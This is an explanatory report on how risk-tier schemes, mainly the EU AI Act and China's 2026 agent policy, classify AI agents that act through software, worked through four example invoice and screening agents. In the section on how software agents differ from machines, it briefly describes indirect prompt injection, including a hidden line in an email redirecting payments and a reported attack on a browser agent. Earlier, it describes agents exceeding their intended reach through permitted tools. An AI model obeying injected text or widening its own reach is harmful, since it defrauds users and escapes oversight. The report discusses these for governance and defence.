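# Risk tiers for AI agents that act through software

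## What a risk tier is and what makes software agents hard to place

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Most current agents run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. They use other software to send email, change records, buy things and move money. A risk tier is a class of systems or actions with its own duties or controls. Governments and companies use tiers to decide how much testing, documentation and human supervision a system needs.

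Many of the risk tiers people now apply to agents come from older schemes for cars, drones, medical devices and industrial machines, or from rules for AI that gives advice and leaves a person to act on it. An agent that can pay a bill on its own doesn't fit easily into either set of rules.

### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding extra code, called scaffolding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scaffolding connects the model to tools such as a web browser and lets it plan and act with much less help from people. An agent's main parts are the model, its instructions, a memory, the ability to plan, and the tools, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator.

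Suppose a firm wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The firm writes instructions in ordinary language, telling the agent to match each invoice to an order and pay the ones that agree. The scaffolding passes these instructions to the model with a list of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a request that makes other software do something, in this case open the newest email. The scaffolding runs the request and adds the email's text to what the model reads next. The model then calls a tool to look up the order, reads the result, calls a tool to make the payment, and continues until it writes a closing message or the scaffolding stops it. If the agent has a memory, it may also store a note for next month that this supplier always bills in two parts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes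 the programmer Simon Willison's short definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The model itself produces only text. What the agent can do depends on which tools the scaffolding connects to the model and whose passwords those tools use.

Tools differ in how much they let an agent do. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A payment API might accept only a payee, an amount and a reference. If a developer gives an agent only that call and two others, for reading email and looking up orders, the developer can list everything the agent can do and add a check that rejects any payment over a limit. An agent with a browser can take any action that a person with a computer and browser could take, according to IMDA. It works by clicking, typing and scrolling. The same click might open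 an invoice on one page and approve a loan on another, so a rule about clicks is of little use, and any check has to work out what the click would do on that page.

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 summary of a workshop that the US standards agency held with about 140 experts, classifies tool use by whether the environment is trusted and whether the tools are read-only, allow constrained writing or allow unconstrained writing. It places both API use and browser use under constrained writing, but it treats the API environment as trusted and the browser environment as untrusted, since anyone can put text on the web. Both kinds of use are common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. All five browser agents worked by clicking, typing and navigating, while eight of the 13 agents for business workflows acted through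 connectors to customer databases and updates to records.

A software agent often works through a third-party interface, meaning an API or website run by someone other than the agent's developer or user.

### Four example agents

The sections below apply every scheme to the same four agents. Three are versions of an invoice agent, which reads a firm's email, checks orders and pays suppliers. Version A drafts payments through an API, and a person sends them. Version B also uses an API, but it pays up to 500 euros on its own and asks for approval above that. Version C uses a browser and pays any amount without asking. The fourth is a screening agent, which reads job applications and ranks the applicants but cannot change anything.

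Not everyone would count all four as agents. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition, so invoice agent A may not qualify. Staufer and colleagues included only systems with write access to a computer, which rules out the screening agent. Anthropic required only that an AI system have tools for taking actions. The broad definition is more useful for comparing tiers. A definition that requires high autonomy or write access already does part of the sorting that tiers are meant to do, and it would exclude the screening agent, which may do more harm than a careful bill-paying agent.

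### What a tier does in law

Regulators cannot study every product individually, so legislators pick a few facts that place a product in a legal tier, and the tier determines the duties. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *Risk levels* that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The EU's AI Act bans the most dangerous practices. For systems in the "high-risk" tier, the European Commission lists duties that a company must meet before it sells the product, including risk assessment, activity logs, detailed documentation and human oversight. The first of these rules apply from December 2027. The Act adds no duties for systems in the lowest tier.

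*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that this lowest class includes every system the other classes leave out. A new kind of product that matches nothing on the lists therefore falls into it by default, whatever the product can do.

An agent's tier also depends on whether the scheme classifies models, systems, uses or single actions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters together with their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window and web access, among other components. The distinction matters because different companies often make the model and the system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers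 of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led it to produce the material.

A use is what people employ the system for, such as sorting CVs, and an action is one tool call. EU law uses several of these units at once. Its four risk levels cover only systems, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, and general-purpose models have their own requirements. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent is usually a system built around such a model, so both sets of rules apply. The Act does not define "AI agent".

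An invoice agent's tier depends on whether the scheme classifies models, uses or systems. A, B and C could all run on one model, and all three have the same use. A scheme that classifies models or uses would therefore put them in a single tier, although C could empty the firm's account and A can only save drafts to a folder. A scheme that classifies systems would separate them if it counts permission settings as part of the system. An agent's tier may then change whenever an administrator edits a setting.

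Classifying individual actions is the most fine-grained method, since it can treat a payment of 20 euros differently from one of 20,000. But it can miss risks that arise from a sequence of actions. An office agent may routinely read confidential contracts and send emails, yet doing one after the other can leak a contract. Anthropic scored its customers' tool calls one at a time and acknowledged that it could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences of behaviour.

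### Autonomy, task, access and impact

Four criteria recur in schemes for sorting agents. *Autonomy* is how much the agent decides and does without a person's approval. *Task* is what people use the agent for. *Access* is which systems and data the agent can reach, and whether it may read, write, delete or pay there. *Impact* is how severe the harm from a wrong action would be, how many people it would affect, and how reversible the action is, which includes both whether it can be undone and how much effort or money that would take.

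Published lists partly overlap with this one. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* proposes that future typologies distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact, but it does not list access separately. The experts at the NIST workshop named access, along with autonomy, severity and reversibility, and some favoured combining several classifications over choosing one.

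| Agent | Task | Access | Autonomy | Impact of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent A | Paying suppliers | Reads email and orders, writes payment drafts | Low: a person sends every payment | A bad draft, harmless if the person catches it |
| Invoice agent B | Paying suppliers | Reads email and orders, pays through an API | Medium: acts alone up to 500 euros | Up to 500 euros a time without review, more if the error repeats |
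| Invoice agent C | Paying suppliers | Any page its browser can open, with the firm's logins | High: no approval at any amount | Whatever the account holds, plus damage on other sites |
| Screening agent | Ranking job applicants | Reads applications only | Ranks unasked; a recruiter acts on the ranking | A good applicant loses the job and may never learn why |

The best evidence that the criteria can rank agents differently comes from Anthropic. The company had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from its customers for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on whether a computer system was healthy scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records at a user's request scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A scheme that ranked these agents by autonomy would therefore place the one running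 health checks higher, even though it scored lower for risk. The scores are a model's judgement, and some of the calls were probably tests. Anthropic treats the scores as good only for comparing actions with one another, which is how they are used here.

Access and autonomy can also vary independently. One coding agent may search every file without being asked but be unable to change any, while another may change files but need approval at each step. IMDA illustrates this contrast in a diagram. Agents with the same kind of access can also differ in impact. An agent that writes to a calendar can move a wrongly booked meeting, but one that emails customers cannot take the email back. The screening agent and an agent that summarises meetings have the same read-only permission and differ only in their task.

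Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far, at 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work, so the share would be different for agents that process invoices.

An agent may be able to do more than its permission settings show. In comments to NIST, Anthropic (2026) described an agent without email access that discovers it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and offer letters in shared storage. Neither agent violates its permissions, and no attacker is involved. An assessor who read only the permission settings would put both agents in too low a tier.

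### How software agents differ from machines

Software agents are harder to place in a risk tier than a car, which is on one road at a time and can be assessed by how fast it goes and who is likely to be near it. A firm can start a hundred copies of an agent almost as easily as one, each logged in to several services. This weakens any limit that applies to a single action. If invoice agent B misreads a batch of a hundred bills and pays 499 euros on each, it has spent 49,900 euros without needing approval. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for overseers to catch every unauthorised step before it does harm, and that people who must approve a constant stream of requests stop reading them properly.

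An agent's permissions can also change quickly. An administrator can extend an agent's reach by changing a setting, whereas extending an industrial robot's reach means rebuilding it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still monitoring it. The same product therefore ran at quite different levels of autonomy depending on the user. Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the deployment and is not a fixed property of a model or system. If so, a risk tier assigned when a product is sold can be out of date the same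 day.

Software agents are also hard to place because they receive their instructions and their working material through the same channel, as text, so an outsider can hide instructions in the material. This is called indirect prompt injection. A supplier's email to invoice agent C might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, directing it to pay a different account. By contrast, a forged road sign might fool a self-driving car about the speed limit, but it will not give the car a new destination. Anthropic says that an agent has no reliable way to tell such a line from legitimate content, and that every added tool gives attackers another way in. Staufer and colleagues recount that in 2025 security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could work as a command to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and that crafted web addresses could extract data from the services connected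 to it. The likelihood of harm therefore depends partly on who can get text in front of the agent, which for C is anyone with a website or the firm's email address.

Finally, the systems on which an agent acts mostly belong to other people. A factory owner controls the floor around a robot and can put up a fence. But the owner of a website that invoice agent C visits may have no dealings with the agent's developer, and existing web standards give them no way to agree on terms. The owner may not know that the visitor is an agent, because only seven of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined publish stable technical identifiers that would let a site recognise them. The agent also depends on the people who run the systems it uses. Anthropic points out that when a tool runs on someone else's servers, its operator can change what it does after the user has approved it, and the agent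 cannot tell.

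## The EU AI Act: tiers set by intended purpose

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Intended purpose is closest to task among the four criteria introduced above. Autonomy and access matter very little, so a screening agent that can only read applications falls into a higher tier than an invoice agent that can empty its owner's bank account.

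The Act has four tiers. The highest consists of banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, the generation of intimate images of people without their consent. The bans also apply to agents, and the Commission considers those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people particularly relevant to them. The second tier consists of high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the Act's duties. In the third tier, providers and deployers must mainly be open about the use of AI. Since August 2026, these transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people or generate content, so they would probably apply to an invoice agent that emails a supplier to query a bill. All other systems are in the lowest tier.

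### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes to the high-risk tier. Article 6(1) is for regulated products. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts, machinery, cars, aircraft and medical devices (which have their own risk classes).

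Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count, such as recruiting and selecting people in employment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive. A use that isn't on it cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2), however much harm it might do, until the Commission formally amends the annex.

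Article 6(1) doesn't cover an invoice agent, because the agent isn't part of a regulated product such as a lift or a toy. Even inside such a product, an agent that only handled money would not qualify, because it would not be a safety component. A safety component is a part that prevents or reduces danger to people or property, or whose failure would create such danger. The European Commission excludes purely financial loss from this kind of danger, so wrongly paying out a firm's savings would not count. It also gives billing controls as an example of a function unrelated to safety.

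Some software agents could still fall under the product route, since it also covers AI supplied as an add-on or a remote service. The draft guidelines compare two home heating systems. One adjusts how a gas appliance burns its fuel to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide or a fire. The other sets the heating schedule from the household's habits and is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold house or a higher bill. If an agent controlled the boiler through the manufacturer's API, its classification could depend on which of these settings it could change.

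Legislators narrowed the product route in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act because the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk. AI used only for automation, convenience or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, shows that the regulation also moves machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. Machinery law will have to set equivalent requirements.

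Office software is more likely to fall under Article 6(2), because Annex III lists kinds of decisions rather than kinds of machines. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples treat AI as high-risk when it materially influences decisions about individuals, especially their access to jobs, education, credit or benefits. Annex III does not list paying bills, moving a firm's money or deleting its records.

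### How the Commission reads a provider's purpose

The Act defines intended purpose in one sentence, and the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, explain what it means in practice. The consultation was extended to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission promised a final version by the end of the year but appears not to have adopted one by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

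Under the draft, the European Commission reads a provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documents together to determine an agent's intended purpose. If the terms of service forbid customers to use the agent for recruitment, but the provider's website shows it shortlisting applicants, the ban would not keep the agent out of the high-risk tier.

The Commission applies the same approach to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as useful for all sorts of tasks and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and the whole system as high-risk. This holds in particular where the system's capabilities make the high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

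Adding a person to approve the results does not lower the tier. The European Commission explains that classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the system's purpose includes a listed use, and a reviewer doesn't change that purpose. Human oversight is also one of the duties of the high-risk tier, so it would be odd if it exempted a system from that tier. For agents, this rule is far from common sense, because the approval step is the main reason invoice agent A is safer than C. If a provider had a ranking agent that rejected applicants on its own and put a recruiter in charge of every rejection, the system would still be high-risk.

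A provider also cannot avoid a higher tier by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third invites the best five applicants to an interview. Each looks fairly harmless alone, but the Commission would assess them as a single system if their joint output materially influenced a decision about a person. It explicitly applies this approach to agents that coordinate through linked actions. Parts that are separable and do not feed into the decision can be left out of that system.

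The draft is not quite consistent on this point. One paragraph limits the rule to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph on exemptions could mean that a tool with a listed use loses its exemption because it belongs to an agentic system. The narrower reading makes more sense. Under the broader one, a tool that books interview rooms could become high-risk merely because an agent operates it.

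### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier under Article 6(3). Its provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
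- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The reasoning behind all four conditions is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The provider makes this judgement itself and does not have to assess separately how much harm the system could do, although the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. The provider must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Authorities can fine a provider that has misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

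Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting who would do well in a job is profiling, but grouping people by age or height may not be.

In the Commission's recruitment examples, the exempt systems often have more access than the high-risk ones. One exempt system schedules job interviews by proposing times, writing to the company's calendars and sending reminders to applicants. Another writes to applicants to confirm that their applications have arrived. A bad fault in the scheduling system could send hundreds of applicants to the wrong building, but the Commission regards scheduling as purely logistical. A tool that produces a "top 5" list of applicants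 is high-risk, even where recruiters are free to overrule it, because the list affects who gets the job.

### Classifying the four agents

| Agent, as its provider presents it | Use listed in Annex III? | Exemption under Article 6(3)? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agents A, B and C, for paying suppliers | No | Not needed | No |
| Screening agent, for ranking job applicants | Yes, recruitment and selection | No | Yes |
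| Invoice agent C, as a general assistant without clear limits | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Unlikely | Probably |

The screening agent's purpose falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers analysing job applications and evaluating candidates. The agent does not qualify for the exemption, even though it cannot change any records and a recruiter acts on its ranking. The European Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as merely preparatory. An agent that estimates from personal data how well someone suits a job is also profiling them, which alone would rule out the exemption.

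None of the invoice agents is a regulated product or a safety component, and paying suppliers is not a listed use. The Act therefore treats the agent that drafts payments the same as the agent that makes them without limit. B's 500-euro threshold does not affect its classification, although a bank or an auditor would probably ask about it first.

The result is less certain when the suppliers are individuals. The employment area of Annex III also covers self-employed people, and the Commission includes freelancers whose access to work depends on AI. If a firm let agent B choose which freelancer received the next order, B would become high-risk because it would be selecting a person. Comparing bids is different, according to a footnote in the draft, as long as the system evaluates the offer and not the person behind it, and does not in effect exclude anyone. Annex III also lists AI that makes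 decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, including pay. An agent that pays a freelancer what the order says is only carrying out those terms, so it should fall outside this category. It is less clear whether an agent that kept refusing a freelancer's bills would too.

Whether these tiers make sense for the four agents depends on whose harm matters. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected applicant has a right not to be discriminated against but is unlikely to discover that a ranking was biased, whereas a firm that gives C its bank login has chosen the risk and will notice the missing money. On that view, the screening agent belongs in the higher tier. But C can also do damage on sites whose owners did not choose the risk, and the Act's tiers don't account for this.

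### Selling agent C as a general assistant

Suppose C's provider presents the same software as an assistant for any office task that a person could do in a browser, rather than as an invoice agent. Its intended purpose would then include ranking applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so under the draft guidelines it would probably become high-risk unless the provider excluded these uses. In that case, even a firm that used C only to pay invoices would be using a high-risk system.

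Access has some indirect influence on the tier. C's browser makes many uses feasible, including most of the office work in Annex III, and the Commission considers feasibility among other things. A provider would find it harder to pass off version B, with its few fixed calls, as an assistant for everything. But the wording of the sales material affects the tier more than the browser does. If C's provider clearly excluded every listed use in all its documents, it could sell the same agent outside the high-risk tier, with the same logins and no payment limit.

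The Act leaves room for dispute over whether the provider or the user determines the purpose of a general-purpose tool, and its text supports both answers.

The case for making the provider responsible starts from the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers only to what the provider has stated. The European Commission follows this definition and makes the provider responsible for assessing the system. This makes practical sense because the provider writes the advertising, knows the product best and profits from its open-endedness. Without the Commission's rule, it could avoid the high-risk duties by being vague. However, the Act separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the Commission blurs that distinction by asking which uses are foreseeable when it determines the intended purpose. Taken literally, its rule could make almost any capable assistant high-risk,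 whatever its customers actually did with it.

Article 25 supports the view that general-purpose AI systems are not all high-risk from the start. Under the article, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and this expressly includes general-purpose systems. The rule would have little effect on those systems if they were all high-risk already.

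Suppose C's provider has excluded recruitment, but a small firm tells C to rank fifty applicants anyway. The firm has probably made itself the provider of a high-risk system, and would have to document and assess software that it did not write and cannot inspect. The original provider must normally help. Under the amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, it must supply technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps C out of the high-risk tier therefore also frees C's provider from helping the firm. If the firm had bought an assistant without any exclusions, it would not have changed the system's purpose and would have remained a deployer, with lighter duties.

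So a careful provider can leave a careless customer with duties that the customer cannot realistically meet. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. It will need to settle whether one typed instruction is enough to modify a system's purpose or the user has to do something more lasting, such as setting the agent up for recruitment.

### A separate tier for powerful models

Autonomy can affect how the Act classifies general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII, and it says that a model's level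 of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The provider of such a model must manage the model's risks, including those from its autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. This partly covers the dangers that Annex III leaves out. However, it does not distinguish between agents, because all four example agents could run on the same model. The firm that gives C its bank login is not the model's provider, so it would have no extra duties.

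In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole authority over most AI systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model inside them. For example, the AI Office would supervise an invoice agent sold by the company that made its underlying model, while a national authority would supervise a nearly identical agent that a small software firm built on the same model.

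### Agents whose behaviour changes after sale

A provider has to define the intended purpose before a system goes on sale, but an agent may later do things that nobody planned. Suppose a user asks C to clear the firm's inbox, and C finds job applications there and sorts them by quality. C has done high-risk work that neither its provider nor its user asked for. Article 25 helps little here because it covers people who modify a system's intended purpose.

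*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls this problem behavioural drift. It argues that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. It says the provider's first task is to list the agent's external actions, meaning everything the agent can do to the world outside itself.

Such an inventory would supply much of the information about access that Annex III leaves out. For invoice agents A and B, it would be a short list of API calls. For C, the provider could write little more than that the agent may do whatever its logins allow on any page it can open, but a buyer could learn a good deal from an honest entry like that. The inventory would also help a provider notice that its agent could reach job applications. It would not change the agent's tier, though, because Annex III lists purposes, not actions.

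The European Commission's preliminary view is that agents need no separate category, because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. The AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The Commission is right about the definitions, since invoice agent C is plainly an AI system. This brings C within the Act but does not place it in a tier that fits what it can do. The argument about drift does not change C's tier, because it concerns agents that are already high-risk.

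### Dates and older systems

None of the duties for high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which are supposed to set out how providers can comply. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026. The law firm William Fry's commentary, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, notes that the detailed guidance industry had asked for arrived in the same week that the deadlines moved.

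The delay also enlarges an exception for older systems. Under the amended Article 111, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private recruiter could therefore buy a screening agent in November 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk duties applying, provided that nobody significantly redesigned it. For agents, much will depend on what counts as a significant design change. Replacing the underlying model might well count, but giving the agent a new login might not, even if the login changed what the agent could do far more than a new model would.

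## China's 2026 policy on agents: tiers set by decision and by sector

On 8 May 2026 China issued its first national policy framework for AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The issuing bodies were the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

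Item 6 of the Opinions sorts an agent's decisions by how far the user must be involved, and item 11 sorts agents by field of use. Item 6 concerns autonomy, which the EU's list of high-risk uses does not take into account, so it could distinguish invoice agent A from invoice agent C. However, the Opinions do not state which decisions belong in which class, and they contain no penalties.

The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism printed beside an English version, defines agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. It sets no minimum level of autonomy, so all four example agents probably qualify.

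### Three classes of decision

Item 6, in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), calls for clear boundaries between three classes:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that need the user's authorization
- decisions that the agent may make on its own

Even when the agent decides on its own, the user keeps the right to know about the decision and the final say over it. The agent must also stay within what the user has authorized.

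One agent can have decisions in all three classes. Invoice agent B matches bills to orders on its own and asks before making large payments. If the firm also lets only its accountant change a supplier's bank details, that decision is reserved for the user. A single label for the whole agent, such as "medium autonomy", would hide the difference between reading an email and changing bank details, which a fraudster would probably target.

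B's small payments are harder to classify. The firm agreed to them in advance, and item 6 leaves open whether advance permission counts as authorization. If it does, C may be fully authorized too, since its owner set no limit. If it doesn't, B would have to ask about every 20-euro bill, unless someone had put small payments in the class of decisions that agents may make alone.

The user's final say raises a similar problem, because item 6 doesn't mention reversibility. If an agent books a meeting at a bad time, the user can overrule it afterwards. But a payment to a fraudster may be gone before anyone checks, so a final say helps little unless the user can exercise it before the money leaves.

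The Opinions also don't specify who draws the boundaries. Regulators would need a list of decisions to do it, much like the EU's list of uses. If the task fell to developers, C's provider could put every payment in the class that the agent decides alone. Geopolitechs lists some questions that a product designer would want answered, including whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers or approve loans by itself, but the Opinions answer none of them.

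### Sensitive sectors and everyday uses

Item 11, which is clearer about who decides, bases an agent's treatment on where people use it and on its potential impact. For "sensitive sectors and key industries", the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's regulator determine which uses to permit. They can also require filing (registration with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platform rules and industry self-regulation.

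The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. The best indication is item 3, which supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. The newsletter Geopolitechs also expects strict rules for finance, energy, government services and the courts, which seems likely but is its own interpretation.

The document also names 19 fields in which the government wants more agents, including medical diagnosis, credit checks, court work and the control of power grids. These overlap heavily with the fields the government would presumably watch most closely. A company therefore cannot tell from this list whether officials will encourage its product or require filing and testing, and they may well do both.

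Item 11 provides no scale for potential impact and no rule for fields between the two groups, such as recruitment. It is also not connected to item 6, though the Opinions leave regulators free to write a rule that combines the two. Such a rule could let a hospital's agent book appointments on its own but leave every prescription to a doctor.

### Legal status and the date of 15 July

The Opinions have no effective date, so some secondary accounts are wrong to say that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026. The official report on the central government's website, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), describes them as "implementation guidelines". The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *China* (2026), records only their adoption on 8 May. Item 11 says that officials are to apply filing, testing and recalls in accordance with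 laws and regulations, so the power to impose these measures has to come from those laws and regulations.

A different measure, the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services, did take effect on 15 July. It covers systems that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), two large chatbot services, Doubao and Qwen, announced that they would withdraw their "agent" features that same day. Users had created many of these agents, giving them a character and a long-term memory. The shared word "agent" probably explains the mistaken date. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told the newspaper that the measures do not cover agents for tasks such as office work or customer service, because these involve no continuing emotional interaction. The measures would not cover any of the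 four example agents.

China may still adopt binding law on agents. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation in its 2026 plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In July, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft revision of the main regulation on internet information services that would require providers to get approval from the telecoms authorities. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted in CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), said these services now take the form of agents as well as apps.

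### Rules and standards since May

The most useful follow-up for the invoice agents is a convention on payments by agents, issued on 24 August by the Payment and Clearing Association of China, an industry body. It applies to the association's members, including banks and payment companies. Yicai's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026) describes three stages in the development of such payments: an agent first assists with payments, then pays by itself under preset conditions, and finally pays by itself under broad conditions. Members must report to the association before offering either kind of autonomous payment to the public. They must also test the service and provide human support and a way to roll back.

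The convention also requires members to sort agent payments into tiers, limit transaction amounts and sign agreements with users that set the bounds of authorization. Members should explore "know your agent" checks, modelled on the identity checks that banks make on customers. The convention is much more specific than item 6, but it is self-regulation and covers the company that builds the agent only if that company is a member.

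On 6 November the industry ministry issued a separate notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. To get a network access permit, makers must have these agents tested and their fraud risks assessed, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). If a device changes significantly after getting its permit, the maker must report the change and have the device tested again. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, adds that experts must assess the plan for an online upgrade before users receive it. These requirements partly address the problem of tiers going out of date after a sale, but they concern changes by the manufacturer and would not obviously cover an owner who gives the agent another password.

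The notice also covers the owners of other software, whom item 6 leaves out. In Zhou's summary, the ministry will encourage app developers to declare whether they consent to agents using their apps. Eastmoney's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which an agent may not call a third-party app unless the app's developer has given signed electronic authorization. Only the stricter rule would keep agents out of an app whose developer never responds.

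Standards bodies have been busy too, mostly with how agents connect:

- In June they published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another and call tools. Standards on auditing and transactions are still to come, as Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, reports.
- On 1 July TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released guidelines on deploying and using agents. They run from assessing an agent before use to retiring it, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.
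- From 29 July to 12 August the same committee consulted on a guide to the security of agents' interactions, as Digital Policy Alert records.
- By October the industry ministry had consulted on plans for a standard that would classify agents' interfaces, and for another on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Leida Finance's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) covers both.

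As far as is known, none of these publications fills in the three classes of item 6 or lists the sensitive sectors of item 11. Beijing's municipal measures on agents, which Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026) covered in October, propose only to "explore" a system of tiers. Yet phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao had already gone through filing in the city, so agents for everyday use have not been subject to self-assessment alone.

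### Classifying the four agents

Nobody has assigned decisions to the classes, so the table is based on how each firm has set up its agent, assuming the agent operates in China.

| Agent | Reserved for the user | Needs authorization | Agent decides alone | Field under item 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent A | Sending any payment | None | What to put in a draft | Office work |
| Invoice agent B | Changing a supplier's bank details | Payments above 500 euros | Matching bills to orders; smaller payments, unless standing permission counts as authorization | Probably office work |
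| Invoice agent C | None | None | Every payment and anything else its logins allow | Probably office work |
| Screening agent | Whom to hire | None | The ranking | Unclear |

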